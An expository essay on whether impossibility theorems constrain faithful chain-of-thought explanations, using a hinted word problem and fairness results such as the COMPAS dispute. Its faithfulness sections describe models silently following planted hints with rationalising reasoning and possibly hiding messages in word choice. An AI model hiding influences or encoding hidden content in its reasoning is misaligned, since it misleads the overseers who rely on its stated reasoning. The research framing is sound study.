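# Could Formal Impossibility Results Constrain What Faithful Reasoning Explanations Can Satisfy?

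## What must an explanation of a model's reasoning do to be faithful?

Before a large language model answers a hard question, it usually writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps read like an account of how the model arrived at its answer, and many people treat them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. By their count, 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought is a true record of the model's computation.

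An explanation is faithful when it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. In practice, testing for faithfulness means testing for several properties. The explanation should contain enough to determine the answer, name every influence that mattered, change when those influences change, and survive rewording. Properties that an explanation is supposed to have are usually called desiderata (singular desideratum). Desiderata can conflict for practical reasons, which better engineering removes, or for logical ones. When the conflict is logical, there may be an impossibility theorem, which is a proof that, under stated conditions, no explanation has all the properties on a list. Nobody can prove or refute such a theorem until the properties are defined precisely enough to contradict one another.

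Chains of thought are only one kind of explanation, and most of the older theory concerns others. A feature attribution scores the importance of each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table), and the scores are often shown as a heat map. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the model has reached its decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, pointed out that this does not make it a cause of the answer. The model may have settled on its conclusion before it wrote the first step, in which case the chain of thought is post-hoc too. They added that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though there are more ways for it to go wrong.

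### A question with a misleading hint

One small example can illustrate all the definitions. Lanham and colleagues gave a model a word problem about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The five answer choices included (B) 24%, (C) 4.67% and (D) 7.2%. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose D.

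Suppose the question now follows a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used hints of this form. The hint always pointed to an answer the model had not given without it, and the paper scored only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. Suppose the model switches here as well. (This combination of question and hint is invented, and so is the model's behaviour on it.) Before answering B, it might write either of two chains of thought, neither of which mentions the professor. The vague one notes only that there are two percentages and that the solution has to combine them. The rationalising one claims that 24% of Huhulians own at least four televisions and concludes that the answer is B.

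In the example, P is the prompt, including any hint; C is the chain of thought or other written explanation; and A is the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The rationalising chain of thought could easily convince a hurried reader, because people also make the mistake of taking 24% as a share of all Huhulians. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its standard terms for this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. The paper's first example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its output will sound right, but it need not reflect how the other model made those decisions.

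Their second example is a hypothetical system that highlights words in its input as the reasons for its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from cases like this that neither human ratings nor improved human performance can measure faithfulness. People who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it dangerous to mistake plausibility for faithfulness, because a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction may be worse off than a judge who reads none.

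"Faithful" also has an unrelated meaning in work on hallucination, where an output is faithful if it sticks to what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates this from reasoning faithfulness, which concerns the model's internal decision process, and notes that researchers often confuse the two. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test of reasoning faithfulness relies on a proxy, and different proxies sometimes give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validation as an open problem. The desiderata below are best read as attempts to specify what the proxies should be.

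### Sufficiency, causal completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) expressed three of these attempts as formulas in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They treat reasoning as faithful when all the information that bears on the answer passes through P → C → A, and as unfaithful when some also passes directly from P → A, bypassing the chain of thought.

The formulas use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, an outcome that is already certain has none, and five equally likely choices have log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The conditional entropy H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains, on average, for someone who has read the chain of thought and nothing else:

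H(A | C) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(a | c) log₂ p(a | c)

The outer sum runs over possible chains of thought c and the inner one over answers a. **Sufficiency** means that H(A | C) is low, so the explanation is enough to determine the answer. The rationalising chain of thought is sufficient because anyone who reads it can tell that the answer will be B, but the vague one is not. Jia and colleagues estimate this entropy with a second model so that the model under study does not evaluate its own reasoning. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes an older test of the same idea that does not use entropy. The test rebuilds an input from the stated reasons alone and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A question rebuilt from the rationalising text would state that 24% of Huhulians own at least four televisions, and the model would presumably answer B again even though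 the question no longer mentioned the professor.

**Causal completeness** is the demand that the explanation leave out no influence that mattered to the answer. The formula for it uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who has already read the chain of thought:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Jia and colleagues count a chain of thought as complete when this quantity is close to zero. In the invented example, suppose half of the prompts contain the professor's sentence, and the model always writes the same vague chain of thought but answers B when the sentence is present and D when it is absent. Given only C, the two answers are equally likely, so H(A | C) is one bit. Given P as well, the answer is certain, so H(A | P, C) is zero. The difference is one bit of information that reached the answer from the prompt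 without appearing in the chain of thought.

Suppose the model writes the rationalising chain of thought whenever the hint is present and the correct multiplication otherwise. Then C determines A, so H(A | C) is zero, and I(P; A | C) must also be zero because neither entropy on the right-hand side can be negative. By the formula, this chain of thought is complete, even though it omits the professor. Exact sufficiency therefore implies completeness as Jia and colleagues define it, although they describe their three properties as logically independent. (This follows from the definitions and is not a result of their paper.) A value above zero shows that something in the prompt affected the answer without going through the chain of thought, but a value of zero does not show that the text discloses everything, because the hint may have shaped the chain of thought, which then shaped the answer.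 Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this in real models, where chains of thought that never mentioned a hint still carried part of its effect.

**Necessity** requires the answer to change if someone changes what the explanation states. In symbols, for a suitable altered version C′ of the chain of thought, the model's answer given P and C′ differs from its answer given P and C. Transcripts alone can't establish this, so testing it requires editing the text and running the model again. Lanham and colleagues did this on the Huhulian question, without any hint, by changing 24% to 20% in the chain of thought and letting the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the choices, and answered C instead of D, so its answer depended at least partly on the chain of thought. If, in the hinted version, the model still answered B after an editor replaced the rationalisation with the correct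 multiplication, the rationalisation would be sufficient but not necessary. How often necessity holds seems to depend heavily on the task. When Lanham and colleagues truncated chains of thought, the model's answer with the full text differed from its answer with none of it more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

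All three properties treat the chain of thought as one block. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, proposed a rival definition that looks between its steps. For each step they find a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the problem. Whatever the model draws from those steps counts as faithful dependence, and whatever it draws from other earlier steps counts as unfaithful. In the notation used here, with Cᵢ for a step and Sᵢ for its supporting set, the unfaithful part for that step is

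I(Cᵢ; earlier steps outside Sᵢ | P, Sᵢ)

The measure adds up such terms over the steps and the answer, then divides by the total information that flows from earlier text to later text. It is sensitive to hidden dependence inside the chain, but it works poorly for the professor example. Every term takes the prompt as given, so the sum leaves out any influence that runs directly from P to A. Two careful definitions of faithfulness can therefore disagree about this example, which is the most common in the field.

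### Showing what would change the answer

Readers often want to know what the model would do in a slightly different case. **Counterfactual sensitivity** requires an explanation to show correctly which changes to the input would change the answer. If we remove the professor's sentence from the hinted prompt, the model goes back to D. A reader could not predict this from the rationalising chain of thought, which gives every reason to expect B.

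*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally defines how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's outputs. The observer sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and forms a mental model from them. For any other input, the observer uses that mental model either to predict the output or to conclude that the explanation doesn't determine it. A good explanation should let the observer make predictions for many new inputs (generality), and the predictions should be right (precision).

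Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a score on the same idea. A second model predicts how the first will answer a nearby question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their illustration is a pair of heart patients who differ only in age. The model gives the two patients different answers, so a faithful explanation should mention age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

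(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 0.3. The 18 models tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so the explanations helped, but most of the errors remained. Some explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

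Researchers have to choose what counts as a nearby question, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. If the new question is too close to the original, the test misses how factors interact. A question that is too different makes the observer guess what the model knows about the world, so the test no longer evaluates the explanation. *Position* (2026) instead describes altering exactly the factors that the chain of thought named as decisive. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) combines counterfactual predictions with a check on whether the chain of thought reveals the influence of a planted cue. Counterfactual sensitivity is therefore relative to a set of changes, which any theorem about it has to specify.

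### Surviving a change of wording

**Paraphrase robustness** requires the answer, or the explanation, to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The term covers two tests, and a model can pass one while failing the other.

The first is to paraphrase the prompt. If P′ means the same as P, the model should give the same answer to both. For example, its answer should not change when the prompt asks for the share of Huhulians with "four or more" televisions instead of "at least four". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats this consistency as a core requirement for reliable systems and gathers evidence that models often violate it. It reports an earlier experiment in which harmless changes to a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A stricter version of the requirement also applies to the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found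 that many researchers tacitly assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, if a method explains two near-identical cases differently, at least one of the explanations is unfaithful.

The second operation is to paraphrase the chain of thought. If C′ means the same as C, the model should give the same answer after reading either. If it doesn't, the model might be hiding information in its choice of words that it can read but a human can't. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of each chain of thought, let the original model continue from there, and found about the same accuracy as before. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) turns the test into a possible requirement that the model behave much the same even when every piece of its reasoning is paraphrased. It also reports that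 paraphrasing can moderately degrade performance in models not trained for it, and warns that even very strong paraphrasing does not rule out hidden messages.

Necessity requires that edits to the meaning of C matter, while paraphrase robustness requires only that changes of wording don't, so the two are compatible as long as meaning and wording can be separated. That is easy for the Huhulian arithmetic, but it may not be for a long chain of thought full of hedges and emphasis.

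### Three meanings of "completeness"

So far, "completeness" has meant either disclosure in the text or a formula that only partly captures that disclosure. Both are versions of causal completeness. Work on feature attribution uses the word for two other properties, and a theorem about one of these properties does not carry over to the others.

**Additive completeness** requires an attribution's scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a neutral baseline, such as a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) states this as an axiom. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives its other common name, efficiency, which comes from the problem of dividing a cost or a gain among several parties. For the hinted question, suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.9 with the full prompt and 0.2 with a blank one. The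 scores must then sum to 0.7. An attribution of 0.55 to the professor, 0.20 to the figure of 24% and −0.05 to the figure of 30% satisfies the axiom. An attribution of all 0.7 to the 24% and nothing to the professor also satisfies it, so meeting the axiom does not ensure that the scores identify the true influences.

**Ranking completeness** concerns only order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calls a ranking complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. A footnote distinguishes this from the additive property. If the professor and the 24% each received 0.35 and the 30% received zero, the scores would be additively complete, but the ranking would be incomplete because two features tie. A strict ordering of the three features without scores would be a complete ranking, but additive completeness would not apply to it.

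### Can an explanation meet the whole list?

Barez and colleagues drew up the best-known list of requirements for chains of thought, which has four entries. Causal relevance means that each step affects the answer, so a step fails this test if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence means that the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning, which rules out ulterior motives and rationalisation. In their example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and given a false hint that the three lengths sum to 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Completeness, in the causal sense, means that the text discloses every critical cause of the conclusion. Soundness means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

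Relevance and dependence together roughly amount to necessity. Soundness differs from the other criteria because a model can reason badly, and a faithful record of bad reasoning will contain the mistakes. If a model took the 24% for a share of all Huhulians, a faithful chain of thought would include that unsound step. Barez and colleagues accept this and write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", but a few lines later they call the four criteria jointly necessary. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. They probably mean that soundness is something to want from the model more than from its explanation.

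Researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation must be. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so any step-by-step account in ordinary language has to compress it and leave things out. On this view, an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also allow explanations to leave out internal operations. They ask for a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified model that gets the important causes and their relations right. But they count omitting a hint as a failure, and it is hard to see how a cause that changed the answer from D to B could be too minor to mention.

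Their paper contains no proof that a single chain of thought can, or cannot, satisfy all four criteria at once. Before those criteria were listed, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They argued that an interpretation loses information because it only approximates the model's reasoning. By the pigeonhole principle (with more letters than boxes, some box must hold two), the interpretation and the reasoning will therefore differ on some inputs.

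This argument is a sketch, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not present it as a theorem. The pigeonhole principle implies that two different reasoning processes must sometimes share one explanation. That is a misrepresentation only if a faithful explanation has to distinguish every pair of processes. Someone who accepts a causal abstraction would let two computations share an explanation when they differ only in unimportant detail. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from the argument that researchers should stop collecting counterexamples to perfect faithfulness and start measuring degrees of it, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. Under a graded standard, one bad case proves very little, so an impossibility theorem would have to show how large the failure must be or how often it must occur.

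## How do the fairness impossibility theorems work?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have already proved theorems of this kind, including approximate versions, so their work shows what such a proof needs. The modern work followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. COMPAS gives each defendant a score that rises with their estimated chance of reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, because about the same share of the black and white defendants who received it reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150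 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their facts right. They were using different measures of fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes similar conflicts in research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Three conditions and a proof

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned the dispute into mathematics. They treated a risk score as a probability between 0 and 1 and wrote down three conditions for a score that covers two groups of people:

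- Calibration within groups: among the members of a group who get a certain score, the share who reoffend equals that score. If 0.3 is the score, 30% of the black defendants who get it reoffend, and so do 30% of the white defendants who get it.
- Balance for the positive class: the people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

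Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of each group reoffends. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as algorithms.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Take a group of N people, of whom n reoffend. If ten of them have a score of 0.3, calibration means that three of those ten reoffend, and their scores also add up to 3. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to n, the number of reoffenders. Now let x be the average score of the people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The two classes together must account for the whole total:

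(N − n)x + ny = n

Dividing by N, and writing p for the base rate n/N, gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Each group has its own such equation, and the two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both. Suppose each group has 100 members, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and reoffenders have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. In the 50% group, the scores add up to 50. The reoffenders account for 35 of that, which leaves 15 for the 50 people who don't reoffend, or 0.3 each. In the 20% group, the scores add up to 20. The reoffenders account for 14, which leaves 6 for the 80 people who don't reoffend, or 0.075 each. The average score for people who don't reoffend is therefore four times as high in the 50% group as in the 20% group.

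If the base rates differ, the graphs of the two equations are straight lines that cross only where x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and there are many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions, though Kleinberg and colleagues admit that it is not very informative.

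### The same conflict for high-risk labels

Courts often act on a label, such as "high risk", instead of a precise number. Chouldechova found the same conflict there, using four quantities. The base rate p is as before. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend, which is the figure that Northpointe relied on. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. ProPublica's complaint was about these two. In any group, the four quantities satisfy

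FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova states this equation without deriving it, but it follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN of them as high risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones (one for every four if the PPV is 0.8). Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the FPR.

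Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so it has 500 reoffenders, and the tool labels 400 of them high-risk. Those 400 are 80% of the group's 500 high-risk labels, so the other 100 labels are wrong. The FPR is therefore 100 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 0.20. The second group has a base rate of 0.2, so the tool labels 160 of its 200 reoffenders high-risk. Those 160 are 80% of the group's 200 high-risk labels, so the other 40 are wrong, and the FPR is 40 out of 800, or 0.05. Non-reoffenders in the first group are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

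In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If we put these into the equation and hold PPV and FNR equal, the FPR is about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual FNR was also lower for black defendants, which widens the gap. Much of the disparity that ProPublica found would therefore have appeared in any imperfect tool that met Northpointe's standard.

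### What the proof of a conflict contains

Both results have the same parts. Anyone who wants to prove a similar conflict, for instance between desired properties of written reasoning, will need them too.

1. Precise desiderata. Here they are calibration and the two balance conditions, or equal PPV and equal error rates.
2. An identity that ties the desiderata together. For Kleinberg and colleagues it is the equation for a group's total score, and for Chouldechova it is the equation for the FPR. Chouldechova's holds for every possible labelling, good or bad, and the total-score equation for every calibrated score, so clever design can't get around them.
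3. A condition that excludes degenerate cases, in which all the desiderata can hold at once. Here the condition is that base rates differ and that perfect prediction is out of reach.
4. An exact list of those cases. Readers need it to know whether the theorem applies to them. If nearly every real problem were on the list, the theorem would be true but not very interesting.
5. An approximate version. Real data almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so a theorem about exact equality might have no practical consequences. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets the three conditions requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

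Chouldechova's result has exceptions beyond equal base rates and perfect prediction, although many authors list only those two, as they do for the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. For example, a tool might never label a non-reoffender as high risk and miss exactly half of the reoffenders in each group. Its PPV is 1, its FPR is 0 and its FNR is 0.5 in both groups, whatever the base rates are, because 1 − PPV is zero in the equation. The three measures are equal across groups even though the tool is far from perfect. This is not a counterexample to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because calibration also applies to the people whom the tool labels low risk, and a larger share of them reoffends in the group with the higher base rate.

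Both theorems also depend on an assumption that few readers notice, which is that the outcome is binary (a person either reoffends or doesn't). In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) give an example in which the conflict disappears once the outcome is a quantity. The outcome is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the model's only information is whether it is above one half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and group membership has no other connection with the outcome. The groups then have very different average outcomes (0.7 and 0.3, by a quick calculation) and the predictions are imperfect, yet the predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction regardless of group. Elzayn and Goldin also give extra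 conditions under which the impossibility returns.

### How much room the theorems leave

The approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is about what happens as the violations shrink towards zero. Its statement does not say how large a violation people must accept in an ordinary case. Elzayn and Goldin gave an exact answer for binary outcomes, provided that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the miscalibration between groups and the imbalance between groups, with weights for how many people each affects, and prove that

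miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

The last factor is one group's share of all reoffenders minus its share of all non-reoffenders. In the example with 100 people per group, the group with the 50% reoffending rate accounts for 50 of the 70 reoffenders (71%) and 50 of the 130 non-reoffenders (38%), a difference of 0.33. If the score's mean squared error is 0.15, the two kinds of unfairness must add up to about 0.05. Lowering the error to 0.10 lowers the sum to about 0.033. The original theorem follows because the left side can be zero without its terms cancelling only if one of the factors on the right is zero.

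Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side an unfairness budget. On the COMPAS data, standard methods for improving one fairness measure tended to worsen another, and they also raised the total because they made the predictions less accurate. A small total does not guarantee that each part is small, because unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other.

Another response is to give up one condition and keep the rest. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) kept calibration but required equality on only one kind of error. They assumed that nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the larger errors, so the only way to equalise is to make the predictions worse for the other group. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that other group with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. Suppose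 non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.15 in the 50% group and 0.10 in the 20% group. Giving everyone in the 20% group the base rate would raise the average for its non-reoffenders to 0.20, so replacing the scores of a random half raises it to 0.15.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative to this coin-toss method makes fewer errors, but they found the result troubling, since few people would accept a court that ignores what it knows about a defendant because of a coin toss. Sometimes even one error measure can't be equalised while keeping calibration. If non-reoffenders in the 50% group had an average score of 0.30, no calibrated score could raise the average for non-reoffenders in the 20% group to match, because even a completely uninformative score gives them only 0.20. The COMPAS data had this problem. On a heart disease dataset, where they equalised a weighted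 mix of both errors, the method added few errors. Requiring equality on two different error measures while keeping calibration brings back the full impossibility.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, were more optimistic. They argued that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may be satisfied if rates differ by, say, no more than five percentage points. Chouldechova's equation shows why this helps. Take base rates of 50% and 40%, and let the tool have a PPV of 0.82 and an FNR of 0.22 in the first group, and 0.78 and 0.18 in the second. The FPRs are then about 0.17 and 0.15. No measure differs by more than four points, although the base rates differ by ten and the tool makes plenty of mistakes. (The numbers are invented, but the equation does the rest.)

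For a related set of measures, with overall accuracy in place of PPV, Bell and colleagues derived a formula for how much room there is. If γ is the largest tolerated difference and d is the gap between base rates, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that can meet the tolerance is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a base-rate gap of 20 points, the feasible area is 0.75 for a tolerance of 5 points and 0.36 for a tolerance of 2 points. These figures make the situation look somewhat better than it is, because the combinations include useless classifiers, and by symmetry half of the area belongs to classifiers that do worse than chance. However, in a separate count using PPV, Bell and colleagues found that many of the feasible combinations perform well.

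They then used an optimisation program to search each of five real datasets for a set of people to select that would keep all three measures within tolerance without lowering the PPV. For a Taiwanese loan dataset split by sex, with base rates of 21% and 24%, such a set existed at every selection size. For a Ukrainian language exam, also split by sex, there was none at any size, although the base rates of 4% and 11% were only about six points apart. Small differences in percentage points can be large as ratios, and the factor p/(1 − p) depends on ratios. The program knew the true outcomes when it searched, so its successes show that a fair selection exists, but not that anyone could find it from the information available before the outcome.

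Another approach is to change the conditions of the theorem. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) point out that base rates are not always fixed, because people respond to the rewards and penalties attached to a decision. In their model, an institution first equalises error rates between the groups by randomising some of its decisions. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply at the same rate. Base rates are now equal, so equal error rates and equal PPV can hold together. However, two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty show that this is sometimes avoidable, but not in general. Their model does not contradict the theorems, since equal base rates are one of the listed exceptions, but it shows that people may be able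 to bring about such an exception, though doing so may require different stakes for different groups.

### Does fairness require these criteria?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that most of the criteria can be violated without unfairness, whereas all of this work assumes that any violation is a kind of unfairness. In the paper's example, everyone in a population gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the people are then randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm uses each label as the person's score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. It doesn't use any information about which room a person is in, and no other method could predict better.

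Room A happens to contain twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, and room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other measures are not:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
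| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, satisfying only calibration within groups. Yet it has not treated anybody unfairly because of their room. Hedden concluded that the other ten criteria cannot be necessary conditions of fairness, although violating them may still be evidence that something is wrong. If Hedden is right, the theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova describe a conflict between one real requirement of fairness and several criteria that are not necessary for it. Hedden also suggested calling the theorems "triviality results", since they show that the criteria can hold together only in trivial cases.

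One objection is that race is not like a room. Hedden concedes that nobody has a history of oppression because of their room, and that rooms do not influence how coins land. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that Hertweck wrote with three others, which holds that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several other positions, including Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable harm to the predictions for others. Hu (2025) criticises calibration, the criterion that Hedden kept. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, it can be calibrated for men and women but will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people, so it does not mean the same thing for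 every group a person belongs to.

Hedden's single example seems enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But it leaves open whether equal error rates matter in a criminal court, where group membership may have affected the arrest records that the score relies on. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that Grant has defended a version of the requirement, and that Beigang has proposed changing the criteria on both sides of the conflict to make them compatible.

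Hedden argued that an algorithm can fail the fairness criteria and still be fair. Smola and Smola proved that passing any finite list of criteria does not certify that an algorithm is fair. Each criterion on such a list compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Two groups can have the same average score while one has scores close to the middle and the other has scores at both extremes. A criterion that compares the spread will detect that difference, but the groups may still differ in some other way, however many criteria the list contains. Fairness in this theorem, however, means that the two groups' data have identical distributions, and many people would not call that fairness. Smola and Smola distinguish this insufficiency from incompatibility, in which the criteria on the list exclude one another.

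The theorems therefore establish that the measures conflict, which implies a conflict between values only if each measure correctly states what some value requires. The encyclopedia quotes Green and Hu, who thought that reading the theorem as proof that fairness is impossible was "mistaking the map for the territory". Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike, but ProPublica considered two defendants alike if they behaved the same way afterwards, while Northpointe considered them alike if they had the same rating.

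Stewart makes a similar point mathematically. If the criteria held for every possible way of dividing a population into groups, calibration would require perfect prediction, and equal error rates would require everyone with the same outcome to get the same score. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions, so the two ideals are compatible even though no imperfect tool can meet both criteria for groups with different base rates. Courts that use imperfect tools still have to choose which errors to equalise. That choice needs a moral argument about what each measure is for, which neither theorem provides.

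## Can an explanation be sufficient and cite only what was necessary?

Even with only two yes/no inputs, it can be impossible for an explanation to cite enough to fix the answer while citing only what made a difference. Wanting both seems reasonable, and researchers ask models for both. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to include only steps that are both sufficient and necessary, and adds, "If a step can be removed without affecting correctness, remove it."

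### The smallest conflict

Suppose a model answers B to the Huhulian question if a professor recommends B (call this X1) or if the model mistakes the 24% for a share of all Huhulians (X2). Otherwise it answers D. In symbols, A = X1 OR X2. In the case to be explained, X1 and X2 are both true.

The model still answers B if we delete only the professor's recommendation, because of the misreading, or if we correct only the misreading, because of the recommendation. A factor is individually necessary if changing it alone would change the answer, so neither factor qualifies. An explanation that cites only individually necessary factors must therefore be empty. But an empty explanation isn't sufficient, since the model answers D when both factors are absent. A sufficient explanation must cite at least one factor that wasn't individually necessary.

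With AND in place of OR, the model answers B only when the professor recommends it and the model also misreads the 24%. Removing either factor changes the answer to D. An explanation that names both factors is sufficient and cites only what was necessary.

Whether the demands conflict depends on the particular case as well as on the rule. They can conflict under an AND rule too. If the professor is silent and the model reads the question correctly, the AND rule gives D for two separate reasons, and neither was necessary. Under the OR rule, the demands don't conflict when only the professor's recommendation is present.

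The hint experiments described earlier avoid the problem by counting only cases where the model switched its answer, so the hint was individually necessary in every case they count. This excludes cases where the hint reinforced a mistake the model would have made anyway.

### When can both demands hold?

For yes/no features there is an exact condition. Call a set of factors sufficient if the answer stays the same whenever those factors keep their actual values, whatever values the other factors take. (This is stricter than the entropy formula, which averages over prompts.) A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any member is dropped. Then:

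*A sufficient set containing only individually necessary factors exists if and only if there is exactly one minimal sufficient set.*

The proof needs only the definitions and does not come from a paper.

1. Every sufficient set contains every individually necessary factor. If a sufficient set left one out, we could change that factor while the whole set kept its values. Sufficiency says that the answer would stay the same, and necessity says that it would change.
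2. Suppose that some sufficient set contains only individually necessary factors. By step 1, every other sufficient set contains all of it, so it is the only minimal one.
3. Suppose instead that there is exactly one minimal sufficient set, and that one of its members is not individually necessary. Changing that member alone leaves the answer as it was, so all the other factors together are sufficient. They must contain a minimal sufficient set of their own, and it lacks the member in question. That makes two minimal sets, which contradicts the assumption.

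Committee votes show how easily the condition fails. Suppose a motion needs six votes out of eleven. If it passes 6–5, the six supporters are the only minimal sufficient set, and each of them was necessary. If it passes 7–4, any six of the seven supporters would have been enough, so there are seven minimal sufficient sets and no single supporter was necessary. The number of minimal sufficient sets rises to 462 if the vote is 11–0.

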